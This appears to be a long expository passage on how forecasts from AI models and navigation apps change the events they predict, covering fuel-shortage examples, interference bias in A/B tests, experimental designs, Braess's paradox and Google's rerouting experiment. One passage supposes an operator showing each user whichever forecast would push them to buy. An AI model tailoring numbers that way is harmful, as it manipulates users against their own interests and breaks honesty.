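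Randomness in the model's answers can matter if readers react to a threshold. Suppose drivers buy extra petrol only when the forecast is above 50%. Nobody buys extra if the model gives everyone 45%, but if its answers vary around 45% with a standard deviation of ten points, about three in ten drivers will see a number above 50%.

Personalisation could reduce the correlation by more than random sampling does, because it can shift the average answer for whole groups of users. A chatbot that adapts only its explanation to the user still gives everyone 60%. One that shifts its forecast towards what each user already believes might give worried drivers 70% and calm ones 40%, so that their errors partly cancel. Few studies seem to have directly measured how much personalisation changes a forecast.

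Different numbers can still lead to the same action. As noted earlier, an operator with private access to each driver could choose whichever number would make that driver buy. Personalisation may also increase trust. In Liu and Sinchaisri's theoretical model (*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 2026), people give more weight to a personal AI if they think it has private information relevant to their decision. An estimator should therefore measure the correlation between users' actions as well as between the numbers they see.

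### One algorithm for everyone

Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Most of their work on it is about hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions across all firms, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement and nothing unexpected happens. This happens because an applicant whom the algorithm undervalues doesn't get an independent look elsewhere.

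Kim and colleagues tested a related worry by having language models rank real CVs. They simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were random. Some of the difference is presumably due to the models agreeing about who was qualified, and that agreement is worth keeping.

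Two papers find less cause for concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the welfare loss in one type of hiring market and finds no grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that one shared system can be at least as accurate as many separate ones if it combines many algorithms, and such a system did best in its simulations.

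This is a good answer to the worry about quality, and it would apply to a forecasting service that averaged a dozen different models, but it doesn't answer the worry about influence. The drivers would get a better forecast, but they would all get the same one, and they empty the stations by acting on it together. Similarly, investors can lose money by crowding into one trade even when the forecast behind it was good.

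### How far people move towards an AI's answer

Experiments on how people respond to an AI's answers mostly measure changes in belief, which come before action. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then received an AI's recommendation, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, they moved towards the recommendation by seven percentage points on average.

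That average includes people who were already confident and barely moved when the AI agreed with them, and people who were confident of the opposite, who moved most. For a forecasting model, this suggests that a surprising forecast changes more minds than one that confirms what most people expect. However, the participants were judging ages rather than forecasting, and the AI gave only a direction, without a probability.

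Liu and Sinchaisri ran an experiment closer to this case, though with only 69 people. Participants made a numerical forecast about a municipal task, saw recommendations, and submitted a final forecast. When the recommendations came from two AI systems, participants gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast and the rest to the AIs' forecasts. With those weights, a driver who started at 30% and saw two forecasts of 60% would end up at 50%. A seven-point shift, as in the photograph experiment, would leave the same driver at 37%.

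People who take an AI's advice don't necessarily adopt its errors. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. The study doesn't establish why. The participants may have used the assistant's arguments and discounted its numbers. If so, how far people move towards a forecast on average would be a poor measure of how far its mistakes spread.

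Laboratory figures probably overstate influence in one respect, because experimenters usually show everyone the advice. In some rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, participants had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice, and some didn't try while others tried and failed. Outside the laboratory, such losses reduce the number of people who see the advice, and only some of those people follow it.

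Uptake also concerns actions, and a driver can believe that a shortage has become more likely without going out to buy petrol. If all the drivers see a forecast of 60%, an uptake of 10% would leave 200,000 litres to spare, while at 30% demand would exceed the stock by 400,000 litres. Either uptake is possible if drivers' beliefs shift by seven points, or even by twenty.

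## Experiments on users, and the effects they miss

An operator with millions of users can measure uptake instead of guessing it from laboratory studies. It can change the forecast for a random sample of users and compare what they do with what everyone else does. Technology companies call this an A/B test, and the large ones run thousands a year. Wang's *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace* describes how eBay runs them. The company randomly assigns visitors, by cookie or user ID, to a group that gets a new feature or a group that keeps the old one. It takes the difference between the groups as the effect of launching the feature to all customers.

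That last step is valid only if each customer's behaviour does not depend on which version other customers got. The search-engine calculation relied on the same no-interference assumption, and a forecast that changes events by influencing many readers violates it.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple linear model that shows what the test leaves out. In this model, Y is the outcome for one user, Z is 1 if that user gets the new version and 0 if not, and ρ is the share of the people around the user who get it.

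```
Y = α + βZ + γρ   (plus random noise)

everyone on the new version:   α + β + γ
no one on the new version:     α
total effect:                  β + γ

test with a share q on the new version:
(α + β + γq) − (α + γq) = β
```

The direct effect, β, is what a user's own version does to that user. The spillover effect, γ, is what happens to the user when everyone else switches. Both groups in the test are in the same market, so they experience the same spillover, γq, which cancels when the operator subtracts one group's average from the other's.

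Suppose the operator of the fuel model gives 50,000 drivers a forecast of 60% and the other 50,000 a forecast of 30%. Drivers in the 60% group buy 6 litres more on average, so the experiment measures the direct effect correctly. As before, this split uses only 300,000 of the 500,000 spare litres, so no station runs dry. The operator concludes that the higher forecast slightly raises sales and causes no shortages. When it then gives everyone the 60% forecast, the extra purchases exceed the spare fuel and the stations run dry.

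A larger test would not have helped. If 90,000 drivers had received the 60% forecast, extra demand would have been 540,000 litres and the stations would have run dry during the test. But they would have run dry for both groups, so the difference between the groups would still have been zero.

Even the 6-litre estimate slightly overstates the total effect on fuel bought. When all 100,000 drivers get a forecast of 60%, they try to buy 600,000 extra litres, but only 500,000 are available, or 5 litres each. The direct effect is 6 litres per driver, and the spillover from everyone else's buying is −1 litre.

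### How large the error is, and in which direction

*Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) reports two early estimates of this bias. Blake and Coey reanalysed an eBay test of marketing emails and concluded that the usual comparison exaggerated the emails' effect by about a factor of two. Bidders compete in the same auctions, so a customer who comes because of an email may win an item that a customer without the email would have won. The comparison counts that sale as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. Fradkin found in simulations that tests of a marketplace's search algorithm could overstate the true effect by more than 100%.

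Holtz and colleagues measured the error on Airbnb in March 2019 by running two experiments at the same time on 2.6 million listings. Both compared higher guest fees with lower ones. In the first, they set the fee separately for each listing, and in the second, they set one fee for each cluster of similar listings. Higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing in the first experiment and 0.277 in the second. About 20% of the first figure was therefore an artefact, give or take nine percentage points, probably because guests who saw both kinds of listing side by side switched to the cheaper ones. The 20% is a lower bound because some guests still compared listings across clusters.

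Another Airbnb test is a closer parallel to a forecasting model, because it changed an algorithm that suggests prices to hosts, who can ignore it. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) reports that the new algorithm appeared to reduce bookings by 0.106 per listing when it was assigned listing by listing. When it was assigned to whole clusters of listings, the estimated reduction was smaller and not statistically significant. The best estimate was that 54% of the original effect was bias, but this was not significant either. If few people follow the advice, both the effect and the bias become harder to detect, even on a platform as large as Airbnb.

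When people affect one another only through prices, economic theory gives a formula for the effect that a standard test misses. In Munro, Wager and Xu's *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2023), a standard test measures the direct effect at fixed prices. The indirect effect is the price movement needed to bring supply and demand back into balance, multiplied by how strongly the outcome responds to price. The sum of the two approximates the total effect when the change is small.

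Suppose stations can raise prices and order more fuel. A 60% forecast adds 6 litres to each driver's demand. Each one-cent price rise cuts demand by 0.5 litres per driver and increases supply by 0.25 litres per driver, closing 0.75 litres of the gap. The price therefore has to rise by 6/0.75 = 8 cents, which cuts demand by 4 litres and leaves a total effect of 2 litres per driver. In a test that shows the forecast to half the drivers, the price rises by 4 cents for both groups. Their demand still differs by 6 litres per driver, so the operator overestimates the total effect threefold.

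*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2020) discusses an example from Heckman and colleagues in which a policymaker tests a college subsidy on a few students. The test can't show that graduates' wage advantage will shrink once many more people enrol. In one version of the example, ignoring this makes the estimated effect of the subsidy wrong by an order of magnitude. The same problem would arise if a chatbot forecast high graduate wages to every school-leaver.

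In all these cases people compete for the same goods, so the spillover opposes the direct effect and a user test usually exaggerates the forecast's influence. When people copy one another, the spillover reinforces the direct effect and the test usually gives too low a figure. Holtz and colleagues give the example of a campaign that encourages vaccination, which may also raise vaccination among the friends of the people it reaches. A bank run is another example. If a test shows a forecast of a run to a small group of depositors, a few may withdraw their money without anyone noticing. If every depositor sees the forecast, enough people may withdraw money to form a queue, which frightens others who had ignored the forecast.

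The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Dhaouadi, Johari and Weintraub (2023) prove this for pricing in *Price Experimentation and Interference in Online Platforms*. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at a price of 10 and a cost of 4, for a margin of 6 per unit. If it raises all its prices slightly, sales fall at a rate of 10 units for each increase of 1 in price. Profit then changes at a rate of 100 − 6 × 10 = +40, so the firm should raise prices. In a test that raises only some prices, customers also switch to the cheaper items, and sales may appear to fall at a rate of 20. The estimated change in profit is then 100 − 6 × 20 = −20, so the firm cuts its prices.

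A test of the fuel forecast could fail in the same way. In the version where 90,000 drivers see the 60% forecast, one in five of them (18,000) set out to buy 30 extra litres each. The spare stock is enough for 16,667 of these buyers. They have extra petrol when the stations run dry, while the 10,000 drivers who see the 30% forecast have none. If the operator counts stranded drivers, the 60% forecast seems to protect drivers, although nobody would have been stranded without it.

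### When both versions learn from the same data

A test can go wrong even if users never affect one another, because many operators keep training their models on what users do. Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a video site testing a ranking formula that puts more weight on how long people watch. The new formula recommends more long videos, so more records of long videos enter the shared training data. This changes the site's predictions for all users, including those on the old formula. If a share p of users get the new version, both versions train on the mixture

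```
D = p × D_new + (1 − p) × D_old
```

where D_new and D_old are the data that each version generates. In the fuel test, both versions would learn from a week in which drivers bought an average of 3 extra litres, which would not happen if every driver got the same version.

The operator can train each version only on its own users' data, but then each version has less data. Si's alternative trains both versions on all the data, with different weights. A separate model estimates the probability that a record came from the new version, and the operator divides this by p, the share of users on the new version, to get the record's weight in training that version. If half the users are on the new version but 80% of the records of long videos come from them, each of those records gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in training the new version and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in training the old one. In Si's simulations,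 this reduced both bias and variance compared with other methods.

The weights restore the right mix of videos, but they can't add outcomes that never occurred. No station ran dry in the half-and-half fuel test, so no weighting of the test's records would teach a model what happens when one does.

### Giving whole regions the same forecast

The operator can capture spillovers by randomising groups that barely affect each other. For petrol, it would divide the country into regions with separate supplies, give the new forecast to a random half of them, and count the shortages in each half.

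If the effect is as large as in the fuel example, ten regions are enough. There are 252 ways to choose five regions out of ten, so if all five regions given the 60% forecast run out of fuel and the other five don't, the probability of that pattern arising by chance is 1 in 252. Detecting smaller effects takes many more regions. The operator would need about 200 for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in shortage risk from 10% to 20%.

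This loss of precision is the main drawback of clusters. In the Airbnb fee test, the clustered experiment used three times as many listings as the other experiment but was only slightly more precise. Based on the published standard errors, clustering required about two and a half times as many listings for the same precision. In Holtz and Aral's simulation of Airbnb in Miami, clustering reduced the bias by up to 62% but increased the typical overall error by up to 75%. Wager and Xu point out that a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has an effective sample of at most 100 if it randomises by country.

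Clusters also affect one another, because drivers cross regional borders and a newspaper in one region can report the forecast from another. Many of the events people ask forecasting models about can't be divided into clusters, because there is only one world oil price and one presidential election.

### Varying the share who get the new forecast

The operator can learn more from the same regions by varying the share of drivers who get the new forecast from region to region. It sets each region's share at random, then randomly picks that share of the region's drivers to get the new forecast. Comparing drivers with the new and old forecasts within a region gives the direct effect. Comparing drivers who kept the old forecast in regions with different shares gives the spillover, and comparing regions at 100% with regions at 0% gives the total effect.

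| Share of drivers on 60% | Extra litres demanded | Difference between groups | Stations run dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | no second group | no |
| 25% | 150,000 | 6 litres | no |
| 50% | 300,000 | 6 litres | no |
| 75% | 450,000 | 6 litres | no |
| 100% | 600,000 | no second group | yes |

However, each share is tested in only a few regions, so the estimates are noisy. An operator that stopped at 75% to be safe would also miss the shortage, because the stations run out only above 83%. It could still notice the danger by measuring how much stock was left.

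Companies often launch new features in stages anyway, and Si cites research that uses these staged roll-outs to detect interference. But the share of users who have the feature rises over time, so anything else that changes during the launch can look like a spillover.

### Switching a whole market back and forth

An operator with only one market can compare it with itself at different times. In a switchback experiment, everyone gets the same version during each period, and the version for each period is chosen at random. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, describe this as one of the most common designs in the technology sector, used by ride-hailing platforms and online marketplaces.

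The weakness of alternating between versions is carryover, meaning that one period's version still affects the next. Suppose the fuel model alternates weekly between forecasts of 60% and 30%. In a 60% week, each driver buys 5 extra litres, which is all the extra petrol the stations have. The following week, drivers use up that petrol and buy 5 litres less than usual. The operator finds a difference of 10 litres per driver between the two kinds of week, twice what the 60% forecast added.

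Longer periods reduce this problem, but they leave fewer switches to compare. Bojinov and colleagues derive the best schedule for a given length of carryover and give a procedure for estimating that length from data. Short periods suit markets that clear quickly. The alternating-day design in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) changes the version every day. Holtz and colleagues consider switchbacks a poor fit for Airbnb, where guests may visit the site for weeks before booking.

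Other changes can also coincide with a switch. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024), which uses data from a ride-sharing platform, treats simultaneous experiments as a separate source of bias. It proposes choosing the schedule by testing candidates on synthetic data built from the platform's earlier experiments.

Another difficulty is that readers remember forecasts. A driver who sees the chance of a shortage jump between 30% and 60% every week will probably stop trusting the model, which lowers the uptake the operator wants to measure. The operator also can't use this design for an event that happens only once.

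### Modelling the market instead

Wager and Xu's solution is to make changes too small to disturb the market and use the results to calculate what a large change would do. On a ride-hailing platform, for example, the operator would randomly raise some drivers' pay by a tiny amount and lower others' by the same amount, leaving average pay and the market unchanged. The operator would then use the drivers' responses and a model of supply and demand to calculate the effect of changing everyone's pay. Munro and colleagues add similar small price changes to an ordinary user test so they can also measure the price responses required by their formula.

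The operator of a fuel forecaster could shift each driver's forecast up or down by one percentage point and measure how much purchases change per point. With figures for the stations' stock, the operator could then estimate the effect of publishing a 60% forecast to everybody. This method uses the full sample of 100,000 drivers and doesn't require causing a shortage.

The answer from Wager and Xu's method depends on its model of the market. The method works only if people affect one another through a few measurable totals, such as capacity or congestion. It also measures responses near the current forecast, but drivers who ignore a change from 30% to 31% may still react to a forecast of 60%. If queues themselves frighten people into buying, a model that omits this reaction will underestimate the effect, however precise the measurements are.

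Tests that give people different numbers for the same event may also provoke objections. Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian (2026), in *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking*, report that the grocery service Instacart ended its tests of different prices for the same item in December 2025, after public criticism. Their design shows everyone the same prices but puts the items with changed prices at the top of the list for some users and at the bottom for others. A forecasting site could similarly show everyone the same forecast and vary how prominently it appears. However, the design assumes users don't affect one another, so it would measure the direct effect of seeing a forecast and miss the shortage.

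### What old forecasts can reveal

An estimator without access to the operator's software has to rely on records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when records of past forecasts and outcomes are enough. The quantity they want is

```
M(x, ŷ) = E[ Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ) ]
```

X is the information behind the forecast, Ŷ is the forecast and Y is the outcome. The "do" means someone sets the forecast to ŷ, whatever the model would have predicted. M is the expected outcome in situation x under that forecast.

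Suppose the fuel model always gives 60% when a tanker is late and 30% when it isn't, and shortages mostly follow the 60% forecasts. Either the late tankers or the forecasts could have caused the shortages. The records contain no week with a late tanker and a 30% forecast, so no amount of data can separate the two explanations. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this holds in general for a model that always gives the same forecast in the same situation, unless the estimator can make further assumptions. Economists who study central banks face a similar problem, which they often address by comparing markets just before and after an announcement.

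The problem disappears if the forecasts contain some randomness. If the model sometimes gives 30% and sometimes 60% in weeks with a late tanker, the estimator can compare those weeks. But the records support conclusions only about forecasts the old model might have given in that situation. For example, records from a model that varied between 50% and 60% provide little evidence about the effect of publishing 90%.

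Discrete forecasts can also help. Suppose the app issues a warning whenever its internal estimate passes 50%. Weeks at 49.9% and 50.1% are almost identical except for the warning, so if purchases jump between them, the warning probably caused the jump. This gives the effect near the cut-off, but extending it to other weeks requires assuming that the warning adds the same amount whatever the circumstances.

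The paper's remaining method relies on the forecasting model being more complicated than the process it predicts. If shortages depend linearly on delays but the forecast follows a curve, any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecast. This inference is fragile because the true relationship between delays and shortages might also be curved.

All three routes require the operator to have recorded each forecast when it was made. Rerunning the model later may not reproduce the forecast, especially if the model searches the web, because the pages will have changed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their methods on census data with simulated forecast effects, so the evidence that they work is still mostly mathematical.

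Language models already give randomly varying answers from run to run. An operator could use the ten-point scatter in GPT-5.1's forecasts to compare drivers who happened to get high numbers with drivers who got low ones. This comparison would again measure only the direct effect, because across 100,000 drivers the scatter averages out to about 0.03 points and the region's average forecast barely changes. To learn the aggregate influence from records, the operator would need variation that all users share, such as one random draw per region per week, and records of many such draws.

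### When the bias does not change the decision

Johari, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Interference Matter?*, argue that a company that only needs to decide whether to launch a feature may be better off ignoring interference. They model a booking platform with limited stock and consider changes that push customers' chance of booking in the same direction however much stock is left. If such a change has no total effect, it can't have altered anyone's behaviour, so no spillover distorts the test and false alarms are no more common than usual. If the change has an effect, the ordinary estimate exaggerates it and is much less noisy than an unbiased one, so the company is more likely to detect it.

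This is useful for screening forecasts. If a precise user test shows that a new forecast adds less than 1 litre per driver, 100,000 drivers would use less than a fifth of the spare stock, and only a strong cascade could cause a shortage. But the argument fails when a change has opposite effects in different conditions, for example if a high forecast makes drivers stock up while pumps are free but stay at home once queues form. Johari and colleagues also accept that a company needs an unbiased estimate when the size of the effect matters. A test that detects only whether drivers buy more would give the same result for an extra 4 litres per driver, which leaves the stations open, as for an extra 6, which empties them.

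## Navigation apps and forecasts that fail because drivers follow them

In the fuel example, a high forecast helps cause the shortage it predicts. Traffic forecasts usually become wrong because drivers act on them, as in the bridge example, and the size of the error depends on how many drivers do so.

### Two roads and 1,000 drivers

Suppose 1,000 people drive to work each morning by either a highway or a side road, and x of them take the highway. With invented numbers, the journey times are:

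```
highway:     20 + 0.02x               minutes
side road:   30 + 0.02 × (1000 − x)   minutes
```

One day everyone takes the highway, and the trip takes 40 minutes. The empty side road would have taken 30. An app publishes these times the next morning. If a tenth of the drivers follow it to the side road, the highway takes 38 minutes and the side road 32, so the forecast is nearly right. If a quarter follow it, both roads take 35 minutes. If everyone does, the side road takes 50 minutes and the empty highway would take 20. The app then recommends the highway, everyone goes back, and the cycle repeats.

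The table shows the average journey over many days if followers always take whichever road was faster the day before (staying on the same road after a tie) and everyone else takes the highway every day.

| Share who follow the app | What happens | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | everyone takes the highway | 40 minutes |
| 10% | followers settle on the side road | 37.4 minutes |
| 25% | both roads take the same time | 35 minutes |
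| 50% | followers change roads every day | 37.5 minutes |
| 100% | everyone changes roads every day | 45 minutes |

If everyone follows the app, the average driver loses five minutes compared with having no app, even though the app reports yesterday's times correctly.

Real apps update far more often than once a day, which makes the swings smaller. Suppose 50 drivers a minute switch to the side road and the app's data are ten minutes old. Travel times on the two roads are equal after five minutes, but the app doesn't show this until minute 15. By then 750 drivers have switched, and the side road takes 45 minutes while the highway takes 25. If the data were one minute old, only 50 too many drivers would switch, and the side road would take 36 minutes and the highway 34.

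The self-consistent forecast is 35 minutes for both roads, which is correct if 750 drivers take the highway and 250 take the side road. Publishing it doesn't guarantee that split, because equal times give drivers no reason to prefer either road. If every driver tossed a coin, about 500 would take each road, and the trip would take 30 minutes by the highway and 40 by the side road. The operator can get closer to the right split by recommending the side road to 250 drivers and the highway to the rest, which is possible with private answers but not with a single sign at the junction.

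Traffic researchers call the 750–250 split the user optimum, because no driver can save time by switching alone. If 375 drivers took the side road, the average journey would be slightly shorter, at 34.4 minutes. Those drivers would take 37.5 minutes and the highway drivers 32.5, so an operator aiming for this split has to send some people on the slower road, and they may not comply.

### How people and AI agents react to the same tip

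Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran a similar game with two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. They first ran the game for 60 rounds with groups of 50 AI agents, each a separate call to the same small GPT model.

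Agents that knew only their own past journeys nearly all changed roads every morning, and the average journey took 96 minutes. Reporting the previous day's times for both roads cut this to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road cut it to 64. Another version of the tip added a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. About 96% of the agents then took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Because agents acted on the warning, the recommended road stayed almost empty and the congestion did not occur. An agent that switched alone would have saved 69 minutes, but few did, even after 100 rounds.

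An exact formula for this game shows where the extra time comes from:

```
average time = 60 + 160 × [ (f − 0.5)² + variance of f ]
```

In the squared term, f is the average share of agents choosing the road that was less crowded the day before. It was 0.96 with no report and 0.04 with the warning. Both are 0.46 away from an even split, so each adds about 34 minutes. Warning everyone about overreacting therefore added as much time as the overreaction did, because nearly all the agents responded to the warning in the same way.

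Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20, the average was 71 minutes when every agent got yesterday's times, 65 when five got the tip and warning instead, and 95 when all 20 got the tip and warning.

Twelve groups of 20 people, by contrast, stayed near an even split, whether they saw yesterday's times or the tip with the warning. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. The lock-in depended on the model, since agents built on Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction but did not settle on one road. The human results suggest that differences between drivers partly protect against self-negating forecasts. That protection would weaken if many drivers let similar AI agents choose their routes.

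### When knowing more routes makes drivers slower

On some road networks, an app can make journeys longer even if drivers settle into a stable pattern. This follows from a paradox that Dietrich Braess described in 1968, in which a new road slows everyone down. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) gives his original example with six cars.

Two routes each consist of a narrow road and a long road, with the narrow road first on one route and last on the other. A narrow road takes 10 minutes for each car on it, and a long road takes 50 minutes plus one minute for each car on it. With three cars on each route, every journey takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

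Suppose an app shows the drivers a shortcut from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second, which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every car on it. The first driver to switch from the narrow-first route to the shortcut needs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes and saves two minutes. But there are now four cars on the second narrow road, so the three drivers who reach it by a long road need 93 minutes. One of them can cut this to 92 by taking the shortcut too. That leaves two cars on each of the three routes, and all six drivers need 92 minutes, nine more than before they knew about the shortcut. No driver can save time by being the only one to switch back.

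*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies a more general case, in which one group of drivers learns about more roads and the others don't. The paradox occurs if the better-informed group ends up slower once everyone has adjusted. The paper proves that this can't happen in a "series of linearly independent" networks, which is one or more sections joined end to end. Within each section, every route has at least one road that no other route uses.

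The highway and side road meet this condition, so the losses in that example come only from overshooting. Braess's network doesn't meet it, because a driver could also take one long road, cross the shortcut backwards and finish on the other long road. Every road on that route also belongs to another route. The condition depends only on the map, so the route counts even though nobody would want to drive it.

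Any map that fails the condition has some set of travel times that produces the paradox. Acemoglu and colleagues expect few real networks to meet the condition, and conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. But a city's map could fail the condition while its actual travel times still let drivers benefit from knowing more routes, so the result doesn't show that the paradox is common. An estimator would need traffic measurements as well as a map.

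Bittihn and Schadschneider simulated individual cars on Braess's network to test whether drivers would reach the bad outcome. The simulated drivers chose routes using either their own past journeys or predictions like those from an app. The paradox appeared with both kinds of information, though the researchers had shown in earlier work that the new road helps when traffic is light.

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) describes another way apps can cause harm, even with only two routes. In its model, a road accepts fewer cars per hour once it gets too dense. App users keep choosing the faster route until it is no faster than the other, and by then it may be too congested to accept everyone who wants to enter. The remaining cars queue at the start, although the two roads together have enough capacity for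 all the traffic. This is more likely when many drivers use the app and follow it closely.

### Simulations of whole cities

Google simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and reported that its Maps app shortened journeys by an average of 6.5% and reduced CO2 emissions by 1.7%. Both figures are for people who used the app, and the simulation used traffic levels from the Covid-19 pandemic, when there was less congestion for the app to worsen.

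In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated where people drive from GPS records and requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings. They raised the share of cars following each service from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, running each step ten times. The other cars took the fastest route with random deviations, to imitate drivers who know the city imperfectly.

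The researchers measured route diversity as the number of road segments that at least one car used. It rose very slightly at low adoption and then fell, by up to 14% at full adoption, because the services send people with similar journeys down the same efficient roads. The effect on emissions varied more between cities:

| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | CO2 per car in heavy traffic |
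|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | lowest at 70–80% adoption, then rises somewhat |
| Milan | 4–7% | keeps falling with Google and TomTom, to 19–22% below the no-app level; lowest at 60–70% adoption with Bing and Mapbox |
| Rome | 10–14% | lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service; four of the six services end up above the no-app level, by 0.5–9.1% |

The Italian news site Contropiano, in *Google Maps peggiora il traffico?* (2026), presents 60% adoption as the point beyond which emissions often start to rise again. The city results vary too much for a single threshold, since Bing's benefits in Rome peak at 20% adoption while Google's in Milan never decline.

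Contropiano quotes Cornacchia as saying that the problem arises when the main roads can't take the extra traffic. Florence's ring road had room, but Rome's was already full. A simpler simulation on a grid supports this. When all the cars were making the same trip, emissions kept falling even as the routes became more concentrated. The benefit levelled off only when a second stream of traffic crossed the first.

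Using several services together gave similar results to using one, because their routes overlapped by 76% on average. TomTom's eco-routing, which is designed to save fuel on each journey, followed the same pattern. Another simulation, *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024), set in Fremont, California, also found that traffic moved best when 30–60% of drivers followed live routing.

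Cornacchia and colleagues consider their estimates conservative partly because cars with and without the app share the same roads, which reduces the difference between them. This affects comparisons between the two groups, but the main results compare whole simulated cities at different adoption rates, so they already include these spillovers.

Cornacchia and colleagues' other reason is that the simulation has no feedback between traffic and the services' advice. They requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic and didn't react to jams in the simulation. They expect that feedback would make concentration worse. The daily swings between the highway and the side road show that it could, but live data could also help, because an app that detects a jam on Rome's ring road can send the next drivers elsewhere. Which effect is stronger would depend on how old the data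 are and how many drivers react at once.

### Google's field experiment

Google has also tested its routing on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (2026), by Google engineers Arora and Kreidieh, describes a study published in *Nature Cities*. For six months, Google alternated daily between its normal routing and a modified version in ten large US cities. The modified version treated about 100 frequently congested road segments in each city as slower than they were, so that it preferred alternatives with similar travel times.

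The change affected under 2% of observed trips. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2% on average across the cities. Speeds on all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. The increase across all affected segments matters more for the total effect, because it suggests that the experiment did more than move congestion from some roads to others.

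The gains varied by city. *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reports that speeds on the targeted roads in Los Angeles rose by about 4.6%. It also reports that the alternative routes took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest one. According to the article, Michael Manville, an urban planning professor at UCLA who wasn't involved in the study, thinks diverting a few cars can noticeably help a road that is close to saturation.

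The two-road example has the same pattern of many small gains and fewer small losses. To move from the user optimum to the best average split, 125 more drivers must take the side road. They and the 250 already there each lose 2.5 minutes, while the 625 who stay on the highway each gain 2.5, and the average journey time falls by 1.8%. Using a model of central routing, *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* by Çolak, Lima and González also found that drivers needed only moderate concern for others to save significant time overall.

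The effect in Google's experiment was too small for most drivers to notice. RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), a hostile opinion piece on a conservative site, gives the average saving as 0.25% of a trip, while day-to-day variation is 40 times as large. On a 30-minute commute, 0.25% is 4.5 seconds. Google could detect the change only because it had data on whole cities.

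The experiment compares two versions of Google Maps, so it can't show whether navigation apps make a city's traffic better or worse. The results also come from rerouting under 2% of trips. Rerouting ten times as many could fill the alternative roads, and the gain might shrink or reverse.

The daily switching also misses slower reactions. If a highway became permanently faster, more people might drive, which would use up some of the gain. Alexandre Bayen, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the study, said in a statement relayed by unwire.hk that the team kept the changes small partly to avoid this. Some years earlier, Planetizen's *Navigation Apps Might Hurt Traffic Congestion More Than Help* had featured him discussing a study from his institute, which warned that apps could help individual drivers while making overall congestion worse.

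Outsiders can't fully check the results because, according to RedState, Google released its statistical code but kept the trip data confidential. RedState also reports that every author works or has worked for Google Research. The journal did have the paper peer-reviewed. The environmental benefits are less certain than the speeds because, as iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* points out, the annual CO2 savings are a calculation of what a permanent change might save.

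### Harm on local streets

Some places can end up worse off even when the citywide average improves. In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. Its narrow streets became so jammed that residents couldn't get out of their driveways. Contropiano describes the same problem in Alpine villages, where traffic bound for the Brenner Pass leaves the main road. According to RedState, Los Angeles made the steep, narrow Baxter Street one-way after apps had turned it into a commuter shortcut.

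These reports come from real roads but have no comparison group. Some drivers would have left a jammed highway and cut through Leonia without an app, so we can't tell from the residents' experience how much of the traffic the apps caused. Still, it is hard to see how so many out-of-town drivers would have found the same back streets at once without an app.

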